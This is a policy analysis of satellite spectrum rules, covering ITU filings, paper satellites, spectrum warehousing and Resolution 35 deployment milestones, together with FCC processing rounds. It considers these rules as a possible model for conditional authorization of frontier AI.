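# Satellite and spectrum milestone rules as a model for conditional authorization of frontier AI

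## How a satellite filing becomes a claim on spectrum

Satellite operators hold their rights to radio frequencies on condition that they use them. An operator that fails to launch what it promised by a set date can lose part of its right, its priority over competitors, or the whole right. Regulators call such a dated requirement a milestone. A government could in principle apply milestones to artificial intelligence, so that permission to train or release a frontier model would shrink or end if the developer missed one. The question here is whether that would work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which laws often identify by the computing power used to train them. Conditional authorization means permission that lasts only while the holder meets stated conditions and shows that it does. Laws already impose duties on frontier developers, but satellite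 regulators have much longer experience with permission that runs out.

A claim to spectrum is valuable because other operators must design their systems around it, and an operator can acquire one years before it has a satellite.

### Slots and constellations

If two transmitters serve the same area on the same frequency, their signals interfere, and the receiver gets a poor signal or none (Galeriu, *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*, 2018). The number of operators that can share a frequency depends on the orbit.

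A geostationary satellite circles 35,786 km above the equator in the time the Earth takes to rotate, so it appears fixed in the sky. An antenna on the ground can therefore stay pointed at one spot, which the Croatian regulator HAKOM counts as the orbit's key advantage. Satellites along this ring can reuse each other's frequencies if they sit far enough apart for a ground antenna to distinguish one from its neighbour. According to Galeriu, operators once kept more than three degrees between satellites and can now manage with two. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, also has a two-degree rule. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the July order that rewrote American satellite licensing, puts the part of the ring that can serve the contiguous United States between 53 and 141 degrees west. At two-degree spacing,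 that leaves about 45 positions for any one set of frequencies.

Constellations are systems of many satellites in lower orbits. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates global radio use, puts low orbits at 400 to 2,000 km and medium orbits at 8,000 to 20,000 km. At those heights each satellite crosses the sky and sets, so continuous service requires many satellites. Broadband companies want these orbits because the shorter distance reduces signal delay. ITU staff have received filings for systems of hundreds to thousands of satellites since 2011.

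A constellation has no fixed orbital slot because its satellites move across the sky. Two constellations interfere when a satellite from each lines up as seen from the same ground station, and these alignments come and go as the satellites move. Engineers have to plan how many moving satellites will share spectrum with each other, with geostationary networks and with services on the ground. The ITU acknowledges that large constellations make this harder.

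### From request to register

The rules for satellite filings are in the Radio Regulations, a treaty of more than 2,000 pages that, according to the ITU, establishes the rights and obligations of its 193 member states. A World Radiocommunication Conference revises the treaty about every four years. In some frequency bands, the treaty reserves a geostationary position and a block of spectrum for every country in advance. In the other bands, access is first come, first served, and the milestone rules apply there.

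An operator must ask an administration, meaning a national government acting at the ITU, to file with the ITU on its behalf. Egypt's telecommunications regulator, NTRA (2021), has a written procedure for these requests. In 2016 the FCC stopped forwarding early paperwork for companies that had not applied for a US licence. Under the July 2026 order, it will send up to five filings for such a company, but it will move to suppress a filing if the licence application does not follow within two years. Operators can also file through a government other than their own. The trade publication PolicyTracker reports that SpaceX, an American company, filed for 29,998 satellites through Tonga in 2023.

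The trade outlet SatNews (2026) describes four steps after that: advance publication, coordination, notification and recording. For systems that need coordination, the first two have largely merged since the 2015 conference. The administration sends a coordination request with the system's technical data, and the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau extracts the advance notice from it. The Bureau checks the plan against the international table of which services may use which bands, identifies the countries whose systems might be affected, and publishes the result. According to Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, the Bureau has four months for this work and other administrations have four more to comment. But the ITU's *Cost Recovery for the Processing of Satellite Network Filings* (2026) put processing at 14 months, down from a peak of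 17 in June 2025.

In the next step, called coordination, the newcomer's administration must negotiate with every administration that started the process earlier and whose systems the plan may affect. According to the ITU's guide to its space rules, earlier systems include those already in the Master Register, the international record of frequency assignments, and any whose coordination data the Bureau has received, with effect from the date of receipt. A filing therefore has standing against later ones from the day the Bureau receives its coordination data, even if no satellite is in orbit yet.

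That standing does not amount to a veto. Both sides must make every mutual effort to solve the problem, a requirement the ITU included to help newcomers gain access. An administration that fails to answer a constellation's request within four months counts as unaffected. If talks fail, the newcomer can still ask the Bureau to record its system if it shows how it tried to coordinate and accepts a duty to eliminate any harmful interference. That duty is unattractive to an operator about to invest heavily in satellites.

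The next stage is notification, in which the administration submits the system's final characteristics no earlier than three years before it goes into service. The Bureau examines them again for conformity and for completed coordination. The operator must also bring the frequencies into use within seven years of the original request. For a geostationary satellite, this means keeping a spacecraft that can transmit or receive on those frequencies at the notified position for 90 days in a row. The administration then has 30 days to tell the Bureau. If reliable information suggests that no such satellite is there, the Bureau can query the administration.

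Under ITU (2023), a constellation is brought into use once one capable satellite has spent 90 days on one notified orbital plane, "irrespective of the notified number of orbital planes and satellites per orbital plane". One satellite is therefore enough for a system of ten thousand, which is why the ITU added milestones for the rest of the fleet in certain bands in 2019.

A system that passes review goes into the Master Register as an active claim. According to Loo (2018), an ITU official, recording gives it international recognition and protection. Other countries must take the assignment into account when they make their own. If nothing is in use when the seven years run out, the claim lapses.

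### An early date, at a low price

Suppose one operator files in March 2026 and a second files in March 2028. The second builds faster and is ready to launch in 2030. It must still coordinate with the first, which has until March 2033 to put up a satellite and may never do so. If the second goes ahead without agreement, it may have to change or stop its transmissions if the first later puts up its satellite. Meanwhile, the first operator can negotiate from the stronger position, look for investors, or wait.

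Filing costs little by comparison with what it secures. The fee schedule in the ITU's *Décision 482 (C01, dernière mod. C25)* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, sets these flat fees in Swiss francs for a filing of ordinary size:

| Step | Lowest flat fee | Highest flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination request | 20,560 | 33,467 |
| Notification | 37,092 | 69,504 |
| Both, with the 10.06% surcharge for 2026–27 | about 63,000 | about 113,000 |

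The fee depends on how many kinds of coordination the system needs. A large communications satellite typically costs more than a hundred million dollars to build and launch.

Fees are higher for larger constellations, but they rise much more slowly than the size of the filing. The ITU measures that size in units, calculated by multiplying the numbers of frequency assignments, station types and emissions, then applying a multiplier for the orbits. The flat fee covers filings of 100 to 25,000 units. It doubles at 75,000 units and triples at 475,000. For some constellations, there is also a charge of 3,200 francs for each interference scenario the Bureau has to examine.

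Each member state also gets one free filing a year, which can't be used for the largest and most complicated constellations. According to the ITU's *Satellite Network Filings* (2026), developing countries sometimes use theirs in shared arrangements with large multinational operators. According to the same document, fees have not covered the cost of processing since 2021, so the ITU's regular budget subsidises filers. The ITU invoiced 8.0 million francs for all filings in 2025. It estimated the cost of processing them at 23.2 million, and later, using a different method, at 15.8 million.

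The fee is too low to separate serious operators from people who only want a place in the queue, so the rules have to rely on the deadline for that. Some filings describe paper satellites, systems that exist only as filings and may never fly.

### Who can say no

The ITU examines and records filings, but national authorities assign frequencies to particular stations and issue the licences. Their governments have undertaken, by ratifying the treaty, to apply its rules at home. The FCC says an ITU filing "does not confer any spectrum rights or expectations" in the United States, where those come only when the FCC grants the application.

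An operator therefore needs both a national licence, which lets it transmit, and an ITU filing, which gives it standing against foreign systems. The ITU can cancel a filing or a Register entry, ending its international protection. The FCC can set conditions, impose administrative sanctions and, under the 2026 order, terminate some authorizations automatically. It also decides whether a system with a foreign licence may serve American customers. An AI scheme based on this model would leave national governments with the power to stop a developer, regardless of what records an international body kept.

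### Processing rounds

In the United States, the FCC handles applications for geostationary satellites first come, first served, much as the ITU does. But in 2003 it reasoned that licensing one constellation in a band would shut out all the others, so it groups constellation applications into "processing rounds". Systems in the same round have equal rank, and systems in later rounds must protect those in earlier rounds from interference.

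The order defines what rank means for the main satellite broadband services. Operators in the same round negotiate how to share spectrum. If they cannot agree, they split it equally whenever interference would raise a receiver's noise by more than 6 per cent. For each earlier-round system in operation, a later-round operator must either reach agreement with that system's operator or show that it will cut the system's data throughput by no more than 3 per cent and its availability by no more than 0.4 percentage points. After ten years, the earlier round loses this advantage and all the operators share as equals.

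Until now, a round has opened when someone filed a "lead application", and in recent rounds competitors then had 90 days to apply. The short window encouraged companies to apply before they were ready, and the FCC had begun waiving rounds instead of opening new ones. From 2027, rounds are to open every year on 1 January and close on 31 October, starting with the four bands that broadband constellations use most. The filing date determines an application's round, so one filed in 2027 and granted in 2028 belongs to the 2027 round.

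The FCC had proposed to assign operators to processing rounds by the date of their grant. Operators objected that they would not know until late in the process whom they had to protect, and that rivals would file objections just to push a competitor into a later round. The FCC dropped the proposal, but it did close off one way of holding a place with an unfinished plan. A major amendment normally resets the filing date, so an application amended after the filing window closes moves to a later round.

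Operators can now choose whether to join a round. An operator that stays out must be compatible with existing systems and must not materially constrain future ones. In return for priority, an operator that joins faces stricter milestones and must post a $10 million surety bond, which pays the government if the operator misses them. The FCC first proposed putting every constellation of 200 or more satellites into a round automatically. SpaceX replied that a system of 200 satellites gets the same share of spectrum as one of 10,000 and can shut out more competitors. Amazon, which is building a rival constellation, argued that a small system whose owner has no real plan to deploy can tie up spectrum just as well as a large one. The FCC dropped the threshold, so any operator that claims priority must now post the bond, regardless of how many satellites it plans.

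## Paper satellites and the warehousing of filings

Amazon's complaint is that a company with no real plan to deploy can still tie up spectrum. Regulators call this warehousing. The FCC defines it in the July 2026 order as the "retention of preemptive rights to use spectrum and orbital resources" by a company that does not intend to pay for the satellite and launch it, is "not fully committed" to doing so, or finds out after accepting the licence that it cannot meet its obligations.

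A company can warehouse spectrum without acting in bad faith. It may apply for a licence intending to build, lose its investors two years later, and keep the licence in the hope of finding others. From then on it is warehousing, because it blocks rivals as effectively as a company that never meant to build.

The right must also be preemptive, meaning it takes priority over someone else's. Viasat, a satellite operator, told the FCC that the longer deadlines in the 2026 order would encourage companies to ask for more satellites than they could deploy, and that smaller systems would have to make room for fleets that might never exist. The FCC saw little danger of this outside processing rounds. Operators outside the rounds get no priority, so an inflated application gives them less power to constrain other operators, and they pay annual regulatory fees whether or not they build.

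Warehousing is something a holder does, whereas a paper satellite is a kind of filing. D. M. Leive, reporting for an ITU study group in 1996, defined a paper satellite as a network, either still in coordination or already in the Master Register, that is not operating and "will never be brought into use". *Orbits and the ITU*, a chapter in a book on space law, repeats this definition. Nobody can apply that test when a filing arrives, because the answer depends on what happens over the next seven years. Yvon Henri, then chief of space services at the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, said in Via Satellite's *Paper Satellites* that, strictly speaking, any project could count as a paper satellite until it is in use. He said people inside the ITU mostly used the term for the flood of excess filings in the late 1990s.

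The ITU (1998) described overfiling as an administration starting coordination for more orbital positions or more spectrum than it needs, expecting some of the requests to fail. The surplus requests become paper satellites.

Wong and Hovstad (2015), two engineers at the satellite operator AsiaSat, noted in *The role of ITU and Cleaning up the MIFR and Lists* that paper satellites comply with the Radio Regulations and expire at the deadline. They contrasted them with "virtual satellites", in which an administration breaks the rules by telling the ITU that it is using a frequency when it has no satellite there to use it.

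### Hedging and blocking

Operators also file for more positions than they need because coordination is uncertain. Suppose an operator needs one geostationary position and thinks each filing has a one-in-three chance of getting through coordination. If the outcomes are independent, it must file for six positions to be more than 90 per cent sure of getting one. If the chance falls to one in five, it must file for eleven. *"Paper satellite" issue* (Henri, 2008) reports that administrations sometimes made ten or more filings for a single real network.

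Some filings have less innocent motives. Wong and Hovstad listed blocking competitors as one reason to file, alongside hedging and flexibility. The ITU added reserving slots for future projects and collecting slots to sell or lease to the highest bidder. But the Bureau cannot determine the motive from a filing, because a hedge and a blocking filing contain the same sort of technical data.

The difference between hedging and warehousing shows up later, if at all. Once one of the six filings has cleared coordination, an operator that was only hedging has no use for the other five and can withdraw them. But Henri observed that administrations had no real incentive to give up resources they were not using, and a fairly strong incentive to keep them. By the FCC's standard, an operator that keeps the spare filings with no commitment to build on them is warehousing, whatever it originally intended.

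### Why overfiling spreads

Every new filing lengthens the list of networks that later applicants have to coordinate with. Negotiations multiply and become more likely to fail, so the next applicant files for more positions to be safe, which lengthens the list again. In the example above, this is the step from six filings to eleven. Wong and Hovstad wrote on a slide that "Overfiling leads to even more overfiling!" Slow processing had the same effect. Henri wrote that delays at the ITU pushed administrations to file still more systems to be sure of a position at the end.

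In April 2000 the trade magazine Via Satellite (2001) had called it a scandal that registering a network took 142 weeks. By September the ITU had cut this to 96 weeks, but the time needed for coordination rose over the same year from 100 weeks to 119. According to the ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002), 1,200 satellite systems were waiting for coordination in September 2002, and administrations were sending in 400 to 500 new requests a year. The backlog equaled two to three years of new requests. The ITU expected only about a tenth of the new systems to reach the launch pad.

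The other nine tenths of filings were not necessarily made in bad faith. If every operator filed for ten positions to secure one, nine tenths of all filings would lapse even though every operator meant to launch. Robert Jones, who then ran the Bureau, called overfiling "completely economically rational". The filer gets the benefit, while other operators, their governments and the ITU bear most of the burden.

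By 2008 the Bureau had cleared the backlog. Henri credited extra staff and money, better workflow, new software and changes to procedures. But he still found fictitious entries in the Register, most of them marked as in regular operation.

The amount of harm that paper satellites do is disputed. Wong and Hovstad thought that operators had "learned to live with" them. Nobody could complete all the required coordination within seven years, so engineers from the affected companies concentrated on the networks they knew to be real and waited for the rest to expire. Wong and Hovstad warned that limits on filing might obstruct genuine projects and do more harm than good. This is the view of an established operator, whose staff can tell which neighbouring networks are real. A new company has less information, and it must persuade investors that an earlier filing on the same frequencies will not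 lead to a working satellite.

### Tonga, Rwanda, SpaceX and China

From the late 1980s, a company called Tongasat filed for geostationary slots on behalf of the government of Tonga and began leasing them to foreign satellite companies (Falle, Wright and colleagues, *One million (paper) satellites*, 2023). Counts of Tonga's slots differ because they were taken at different stages. *Orbits and the ITU* cites a 1993 law review article on Tonga's claim to sixteen positions. Henri's table of the Register in 2008 lists five positions where Tonga had declared frequencies in use. At most five of the original sixteen were therefore in declared use by 2008, and the number actually in use may have been lower, given Henri's findings about false entries.

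Tonga overfiled by the ITU's definition, which includes collecting slots in order to lease them. But the terms "paper satellites" and "warehousing" fit only the slots that stood empty, because where a tenant put up a satellite, somebody was bearing the cost and using the spectrum. The satellite organisation Intelsat objected in June 1990, but it argued only that Tonga had gone against the spirit of the ITU's rules.

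In September 2021 Rwanda's government filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites. Media reports linked it to E-Space, a French company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In June 2023 France filed for a further E-Space constellation of 116,640 satellites. A trade report that Falle and colleagues cite described the Rwandan network as scaled back, and in January 2026 Hill wrote in PolicyTracker's *Weekly Wrap* that none of its satellites had reached orbit. Many commentators call Cinnamon-937 a paper filing, and they are probably right. Under the seven-year rule, though, whatever remains of it has until September 2028 to produce its first satellite, and until then later applicants on the same frequencies must take it into account.

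SpaceX filed for a satellite constellation through Tonga in October 2023. PolicyTracker's figure of 29,998 satellites appears to be a slip, since the first report of the filing, de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*, gives 29,988. The second phase of Starlink, SpaceX's broadband constellation, has exactly the same number of satellites, based on adding up the orbits listed in *Forecasting the occupancy of satellite megaconstellations in SKA observations* (2026), and nearly the same altitudes. The ITU's website at first named only Tonga, according to Kan's *Starlink Upgrade Incoming?* (2023). The ITU later confirmed that SpaceX was behind the filing but, as Mezha.Media reported, could not confirm that it was for additional satellites.

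SpaceX was most likely claiming another frequency band, the W-band, for satellites it already planned to launch. It had about 9,357 satellites in orbit by January 2026, so "paper satellite" is the wrong name for what it filed. The space-law writer L. Perek suggested in 2004 that the problem is one of paper radio stations, which fits this case better because the satellites may well fly without ever transmitting in the W-band. If SpaceX is keeping the band in reserve with no commitment to use it, it is warehousing spectrum, even though it builds more satellites than any other company.

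China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Two systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Both came from the Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation, which, according to Hill, registered as an organisation one day after the two applications were filed. SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* reports that each system has 3,660 orbital planes and that the two look like parts of one strategic effort. By January, CTC-1 had reached the coordination request stage and CTC-2 had only advance publication information, and the Bureau had examined neither.

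Launching both systems in full within the fourteen years that ITU rules allow would mean launching about 13,800 satellites a year. China launched 92 rockets in 2025, a national record. At that rate, each rocket would have to carry 150 of these satellites and nothing else.

In *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, Grey (2026), a legal contributor to SatNews, concluded from the scale of the filings that they were not a near-term deployment plan and described such filings as state weapons. Chinese news outlets called the filings lawful but also said they were not a final deployment plan, according to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*. SpaceNews suggested that China wanted to keep its options open and avoid being crowded out by earlier Western filings. These accounts disagree about China's motives but agree that it has not committed to building 193,428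 satellites. Under the FCC's standard, holding priority over other filings without being fully committed to building the satellites is warehousing. Some of the satellites may still be built, since China is already building two constellations of more than 10,000 satellites each and could use the new filings for later ones.

### Counting the filings

Falle and colleagues, writing in *Science*, counted the constellations of ten or more satellites that entered the ITU's "as received" database from 2017 through 2022, and tried to exclude repeat filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations totaling over a million satellites, more than 115 times the number then operating in orbit.

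| Size of constellation | Number filed, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|
| 10 satellites or more | over 300 |
| Over 1,000 | over 90 |
| Over 5,000 | 23 |
| Over 10,000 | 8 |

China filed about 65 of the constellations and the United States about 45. A few enormous requests account for much of the total number of satellites, and Rwanda's alone makes up about a third. The paper predicted that most of the satellites would never fly. It cited ordinary causes such as a loss of funding, as well as companies that inflate their numbers to attract investors or sell the spectrum rights.

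Filings have grown since. *SNIFFLES I* (2026), a study of satellite interference with radio astronomy, cites an informal communication from the ITU's filing branch that put the total at 1.8 million satellites by November 2025. That total may include the repeats that Falle and colleagues removed, so it does not show that filings nearly doubled. It also predates China's December filings and SpaceX's January application to the FCC for a million orbital data centres. Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (June 2026) gives a higher figure for China, but it relays another outlet's report and may describe a running total. The ITU's own annual figures do show growth. In *ITU Statement*, Glaude (2025) told a United Nations committee that filings for non-geostationary systems had risen steadily since 2019, while coordination requests for geostationary ones kept falling.

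Falle and colleagues counted more than 900,000 satellites filed after the ITU adopted its milestones in 2019, and concluded that the milestones had done little to deter speculation. That is a fair judgment on deterrence, but it is too early to say whether milestones will remove filings for satellites that nobody builds, because a constellation filed in January 2020 can wait until 2027 to launch its first satellite and until 2029 to meet its first milestone. Hill calculates that an applicant could hold spectrum for fourteen years before the last deadline.

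An early filing date also matters more at the ITU than in the United States. As *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026) explains, the ITU has no default rule for splitting a band between constellations and no date after which an earlier filer's priority expires. Two constellations that share a band equally over American territory return to first-come priority when they are over the ocean. A company with a good position in an FCC processing round therefore still has reason to file early at the ITU, or to find a government that will file for it.

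### Choosing a government

Tonga, Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX. The United Kingdom, France and Mexico have filed for OneWeb, a rival broadband constellation. Papua New Guinea has filed for the American company Omnispace, and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. By 2024, according to Glaude, 99 administrations had filings for non-geostationary systems.

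Governments differ in the fees they charge operators, how closely they examine operators' plans and how much they reveal about who is behind a filing. Falle and colleagues think companies probably weigh these differences, and compare the result to flags of convenience in shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with light regulation and lax enforcement. They do not accuse Rwanda, Papua New Guinea or Solomon Islands of bad faith, and point out that filing gives such countries a way into a fast-growing industry. The pattern of filings they present shows that operators can choose their regulator, but not how often they choose one for its leniency. Falle and colleagues note that Wyler's existing links to Rwanda could also explain the choice of that country.

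Competition between governments can also lead strict regulators, such as the FCC, to relax their rules to match more permissive countries. In 2026 the FCC decided to forward filings for companies that had not applied for a licence, which it said would "level the playing field" with foreign operators whose governments don't require an application first. After Lockheed Martin warned of speculative filings, the FCC halved the time it had proposed to give such companies to apply, over an objection from Amazon.

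An operator can also divide one constellation among several filings. SpaceX split the second generation of Starlink among about 22 filings. The ITU limits how much radio power a constellation may direct towards the paths that geostationary satellites use, and it has found that some operators split their filings to pass tests that the whole system would fail. As of 2023, the ITU advised against this practice but had not prohibited it.

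### Due diligence and fees

The ITU had tried two other remedies for overfiling before it turned to milestones, and both date from the late 1990s.

The 1997 World Radiocommunication Conference adopted administrative due diligence, which requires governments to give evidence that a satellite is on order. They must name the operator, manufacturer and launch company, and give the contractual delivery and launch dates. If the information does not arrive in time, the ITU removes the network from the queue and other applicants can ignore it.

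This demands more than a filing does, but a network keeps its place until the information is due, so the rule does little to discourage filing. It also leaves out some frequency bands, and the ITU has to rely on what governments report. Henri wrote in 2008 that enforcement rested mainly on governments' goodwill, which tended to fail when money was at stake. Kalpak Gude, then a lawyer at Intelsat, told Via Satellite that governments seldom challenge each other's claims. In 2009 the Bureau took a more active approach and began writing to administrations about doubtful entries, with copies to the operators, but it still depended on honest replies.

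The 1997 conference also considered financial due diligence. Under one proposal, an applicant would pay a deposit and get it back when the satellite entered service. Supporters wanted the deposit to be large enough to discourage paper satellites without deterring genuine ones. They expected governments to hold back a request until the operator had the money, and operators to examine their own plans more carefully. Other proposals would have charged an annual fee for as long as a network stayed in coordination or in the Register, so that holding an unused claim became more expensive every year.

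Either measure could have affected those who kept spare filings as a hedge, as well as speculators. The conference could not agree on the measures, and several delegations doubted that it had the authority to impose them. It postponed the decision until governments had some experience with administrative due diligence.

In 1998 the ITU adopted cost recovery, a fee to cover the work of processing a filing. Satellite operators were reluctant to pay even that, and some developing countries argued that fees violated the principle of fair access to orbit. A conference in 2000 voted to cancel any filing whose fee was six months overdue, but in 2002 governments were still arguing over whether to put the decision into effect. That year the ITU conceded that fees had discouraged casual filing but had not ended the problem. Falle and colleagues likewise credit the fees with eventually curbing some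 of the speculation in geostationary slots.

A fee based on cost is a limited deterrent, because the work of examining a filing does not depend on what the claim is worth. The ITU still calculates its fee from the workload. According to the ITU, an expert group estimated in 2024 that a rejected advance publication notice costs the Bureau 70 to 80 per cent as much as a normal one, and that the share is closer to 40 per cent for other rejected filings. Such figures help the ITU balance its books but do not show what fee would stop a speculator from filing, and member states have rejected fees designed to find that price. Falle and colleagues have since proposed higher charges for large constellations, limits on their size, or a bond that the operator recovers after removing its satellites from orbit.

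## What the milestone rules require

The ITU's fees do not restrain the operators behind the largest constellations, which leaves the milestones to do so. Mario Maniewicz, director of the Radiocommunication Bureau, made this point about fees in March 2026 to the Radio Regulations Board, the twelve-member body that decides disputed cases under the treaty. He credited fees with ending the earlier flood of filings for geostationary satellites that existed only on paper, a stronger claim than the ITU made in 2002, but said that wealthy constellation operators could easily afford them. The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record that the Board agreed, concluding that the fees were not discouraging unrealistic filings for thousands of satellites.

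A holder that meets its milestone keeps the right. An expiry date instead ends the right on a set date regardless of what the holder has done with it, as when an FCC processing round loses its priority after ten years.

Milestones also differ from checks of good faith, such as the due diligence the ITU introduced in 1997. An operator can satisfy due diligence with a signed contract and still never launch. It also needs to do so only once for the whole system, whereas milestones recur and grow with the size of the claim.

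The ITU's seven-year deadline for bringing a system into use is a milestone, but it is demanding only for a geostationary network, which consists of a single satellite.

### The ITU's schedule

Resolution 35, which the 2019 World Radiocommunication Conference adopted and the 2023 conference revised, sets the milestones for the rest of a constellation. *A milestone approach for NGSO systems* (Zhang, 2022), a presentation for the ITU's space department, described the 2019 version as a balance between spectrum warehousing, coordination and operational requirements.

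The first satellite is still due within seven years of the original request. Operators must then have 10 per cent of the satellites in the filing in orbit two years after that deadline, 50 per cent after five years, and 100 per cent after seven, which is fourteen years after the request. The ITU labels the four stages M0 to M3. It counts the later dates from the end of the seven-year period, so launching early does not bring them forward.

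A constellation of 1,584 satellites, the size of several filings used for Starlink, must have one satellite in orbit by year seven, 158 by year nine, 792 by year twelve and all 1,584 by year fourteen. After year seven, an operator that does the minimum at each stage launches about 80 satellites a year for two years, then about 210 a year for three, then almost 400 a year for the last two. Because most of the work comes at the end, an operator that cannot finish may pass the first two tests easily. By the time it fails one, its competitors will have planned around the full system for at least twelve years.

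The schedule applies only to satellite communications and broadcasting services in certain frequency bands. In other bands, an operator still secures its claim for the whole constellation with the first satellite.

Resolution 35 also covers older filings, but it gave their operators time to build. According to the ITU's *Implementation of Resolution 35 (WRC-19)* (2021), all systems whose seven-year periods ended before 2021 follow the same calendar. They had to report on the 10 per cent stage by 1 February 2023 and on the 50 per cent stage by 1 February 2026, and they must report on the last stage by 1 February 2028. Each reporting deadline falls a month after the milestone itself.

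A constellation that reaches 100 per cent must then stay close to it, because satellites fail or fall out of orbit and an operator might not replace them. If N is the number of satellites in the filing, the smallest number that must remain in service is

X = N − 67·log10(N)

For N = 1,584, the logarithm is about 3.2 and the allowance about 214, so X is about 1,370. The operator can lose 13.5 per cent of its fleet before it falls below X. The allowance grows much more slowly than the constellation, and with 10,000 satellites it is 268, or less than 3 per cent. The formula is useful only for large systems, since it gives a negative number for fewer than about 145 satellites. An administration whose system stays below X has to tell the Bureau.

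### Reports and evidence

The administration, rather than the operator, must report to the Bureau within 30 days after the end of each stage. For each satellite, it gives the launch vehicle, the launch date, the orbit and the frequencies the satellite can use. The reporting software checks for obvious data-entry errors. If no report arrives, the Bureau sends reminders before it takes any action.

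A satellite counts toward a milestone only in the frequency bands it can use, so an operator could pass in one band and fail in another if some of its satellites lacked the equipment for both. The published result for STEAM-2B, a Norwegian filing of 1,584 satellites, lists three bands separately. ITU staff found 159 satellites deployed in each band, and the minimum was 158.

The Bureau posts each report on its website "as received", with any accompanying letter, so rivals can read the data before the ITU has examined them. The Bureau publishes its own finding later in its regular circular, sometimes much later. The United Kingdom's report on a system called THEO reached the ITU on 1 July 2025, and the Bureau published it in the circular on 14 April 2026. During those nine months, operators working out how much of THEO they had to plan around had only the British government's account.

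An administration must now match each satellite in its report to a particular satellite in its filing. For reports from before 2025, the Bureau did not know which satellite filled which place in the constellation. The ITU explains that the Bureau assigned the satellites in order when it converted the old records, and that it plans to correct the entries as better data arrive.

The Bureau can check a government's reports against the satellites' positions, though it does not inspect the satellites themselves. Germany told the Bureau that COURIER-3, a small constellation, had gone out of service on 2 November 2024, when two satellites left orbit. The Bureau had noticed that both had been far from their notified orbits since 3 March, and Germany accepted the earlier date. The Bureau judged that Germany had acted in good faith and did not penalize it for reporting late.

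The Bureau asked China for proof that its network BLMIT-1 was in continuous operation and for the name of the satellite. It sent two reminders and got no answer. In July 2026 the Board ordered the Bureau to delete the network from the Master Register, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

Both cases arose under the general rules on Register entries, not Resolution 35, but they show how far the Bureau can check a milestone report. Anyone with tracking data can confirm that a satellite exists and where it is, but the data don't show whether it carries a working transmitter for a given band. For that, the Bureau depends mostly on information from the administration.

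### The record so far

The ITU keeps a public table of the systems that are subject to Resolution 35. In the version of April 2025 it has 29 entries, a few of which are parts of the same constellation with different deadlines. Twenty-four had passed the first stage, that of the single satellite. Results at the 10 per cent stage were more mixed:

| Position at the 10 per cent stage, April 2025 | Entries |
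|---|---|
| Met | 7 |
| Not met | 3 |
| Not met, but excused under a special clause | 2 |
| Report received, no finding yet | 1 |
| Constellation already complete | 4 |
| Stage not yet reached | 12 |

Seven of the twelve entries with a finding had passed. This share does not measure how many paper satellites the rule removes, because the table covers only systems that administrations have notified, and an operator that never launches anything loses its filing at the seven-year deadline without reaching the 10 per cent stage.

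The systems that passed did so by small margins. The minimum is a tenth of the filing, rounded down:

| Filing | Administration | Satellites in the filing | Needed | Listed as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 440 | 442 |
| STEAM-2 | Norway | 1,312 | 131 | 133 |
| L5 (two entries) | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 269 | 279 |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | 77 |
| O3B-A and O3B-B (each) | United Kingdom | 24 | 2 | 2 |

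O3B-A and O3B-B passed with 8.3 per cent of their satellites because of the rounding. The figures for STEAM-1 and STEAM-2 are more surprising, because SpaceX uses both filings for Starlink and had thousands of satellites in orbit when their milestones fell due in June 2023. The table evidently lists only the satellites that Norway reported for the milestone, not the whole fleet. A reader therefore cannot tell whether an operator barely reached the minimum or chose to report no more than it needed.

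The failures are also hard to interpret. O3B-C is listed with 4 of 40 satellites, exactly a tenth, yet the ITU marks the stage as missed. The total of 40 may date from after the deadline. The two excused entries, Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1 and 3ECOM-3, each had one satellite out of 288.

Some administrations still leave their reports until late. France's report on MCSAT LEO reached the ITU on 1 February 2023, the last day allowed. Norway's report on STEAM-2B arrived on 22 December 2025, ten days before the milestone. Canada reported that its MULTUS system passed the 10 per cent mark with a launch on 11 January 2026, more than six months after the original date, which the Board had already extended.

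The 50 per cent stage for the older systems fell due on 1 January 2026. The April 2025 table has no results for it, and in July 2026 the Board only took note of the director's report on Resolution 35. The table does show how many satellites each system needed: 12 each for O3B-A and O3B-B, 387 for MCSAT LEO, and 59 for Canada's COMMSTELLATION, which had missed the 10 per cent stage with only one satellite.

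The largest of the older systems is L5, the British filing that OneWeb uses. It needed 1,346 satellites, and OneWeb's fleet has a little over 600. Unless the United Kingdom had already reduced the filing, L5 almost certainly missed the milestone. OneWeb is a working broadband network with customers, but a miss would show that the company had filed for far more satellites than it built. The milestone is meant to detect that as well as paper satellites.

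The result is clearer for Liechtenstein's filings, which come under the later calendar. Open Cosmos, a satellite manufacturer, wants to use them for a 576-satellite broadband constellation. It had to have 144 satellites in orbit by 10 June 2026 and another 144 by 18 September, according to SpaceNews' *Open Cosmos seeks deadline extension for broadband constellation*. SatNews' *Open Cosmos Seeks One-Year ITU Regulatory Extension After Missing Constellation Deployment Milestones* (2026) reported in October that the company missed both dates and is seeking another year. The filings have now missed the 10 per cent and 50 per cent stages, five years after passing the single-satellite test.

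### American satellite licences

The FCC sets its own milestones and counts them from the date it grants the licence. Part 25 of its rules, which it is replacing, gives a geostationary operator five years to launch its satellite and start operating. A constellation operator has six years to put half of its authorized satellites into service and nine years to complete the system.

Before the July 2026 order, the FCC proposed replacing the six- and nine-year deadlines with the ITU's timetable for every constellation. Most companies that commented supported this. Amazon and Kepler argued that the ITU's stages made better checkpoints, and others argued that American companies should not face earlier deadlines than foreign rivals. But several companies, including SpaceX, objected to longer deadlines inside processing rounds, where one operator's unused rights limit what later operators can do.

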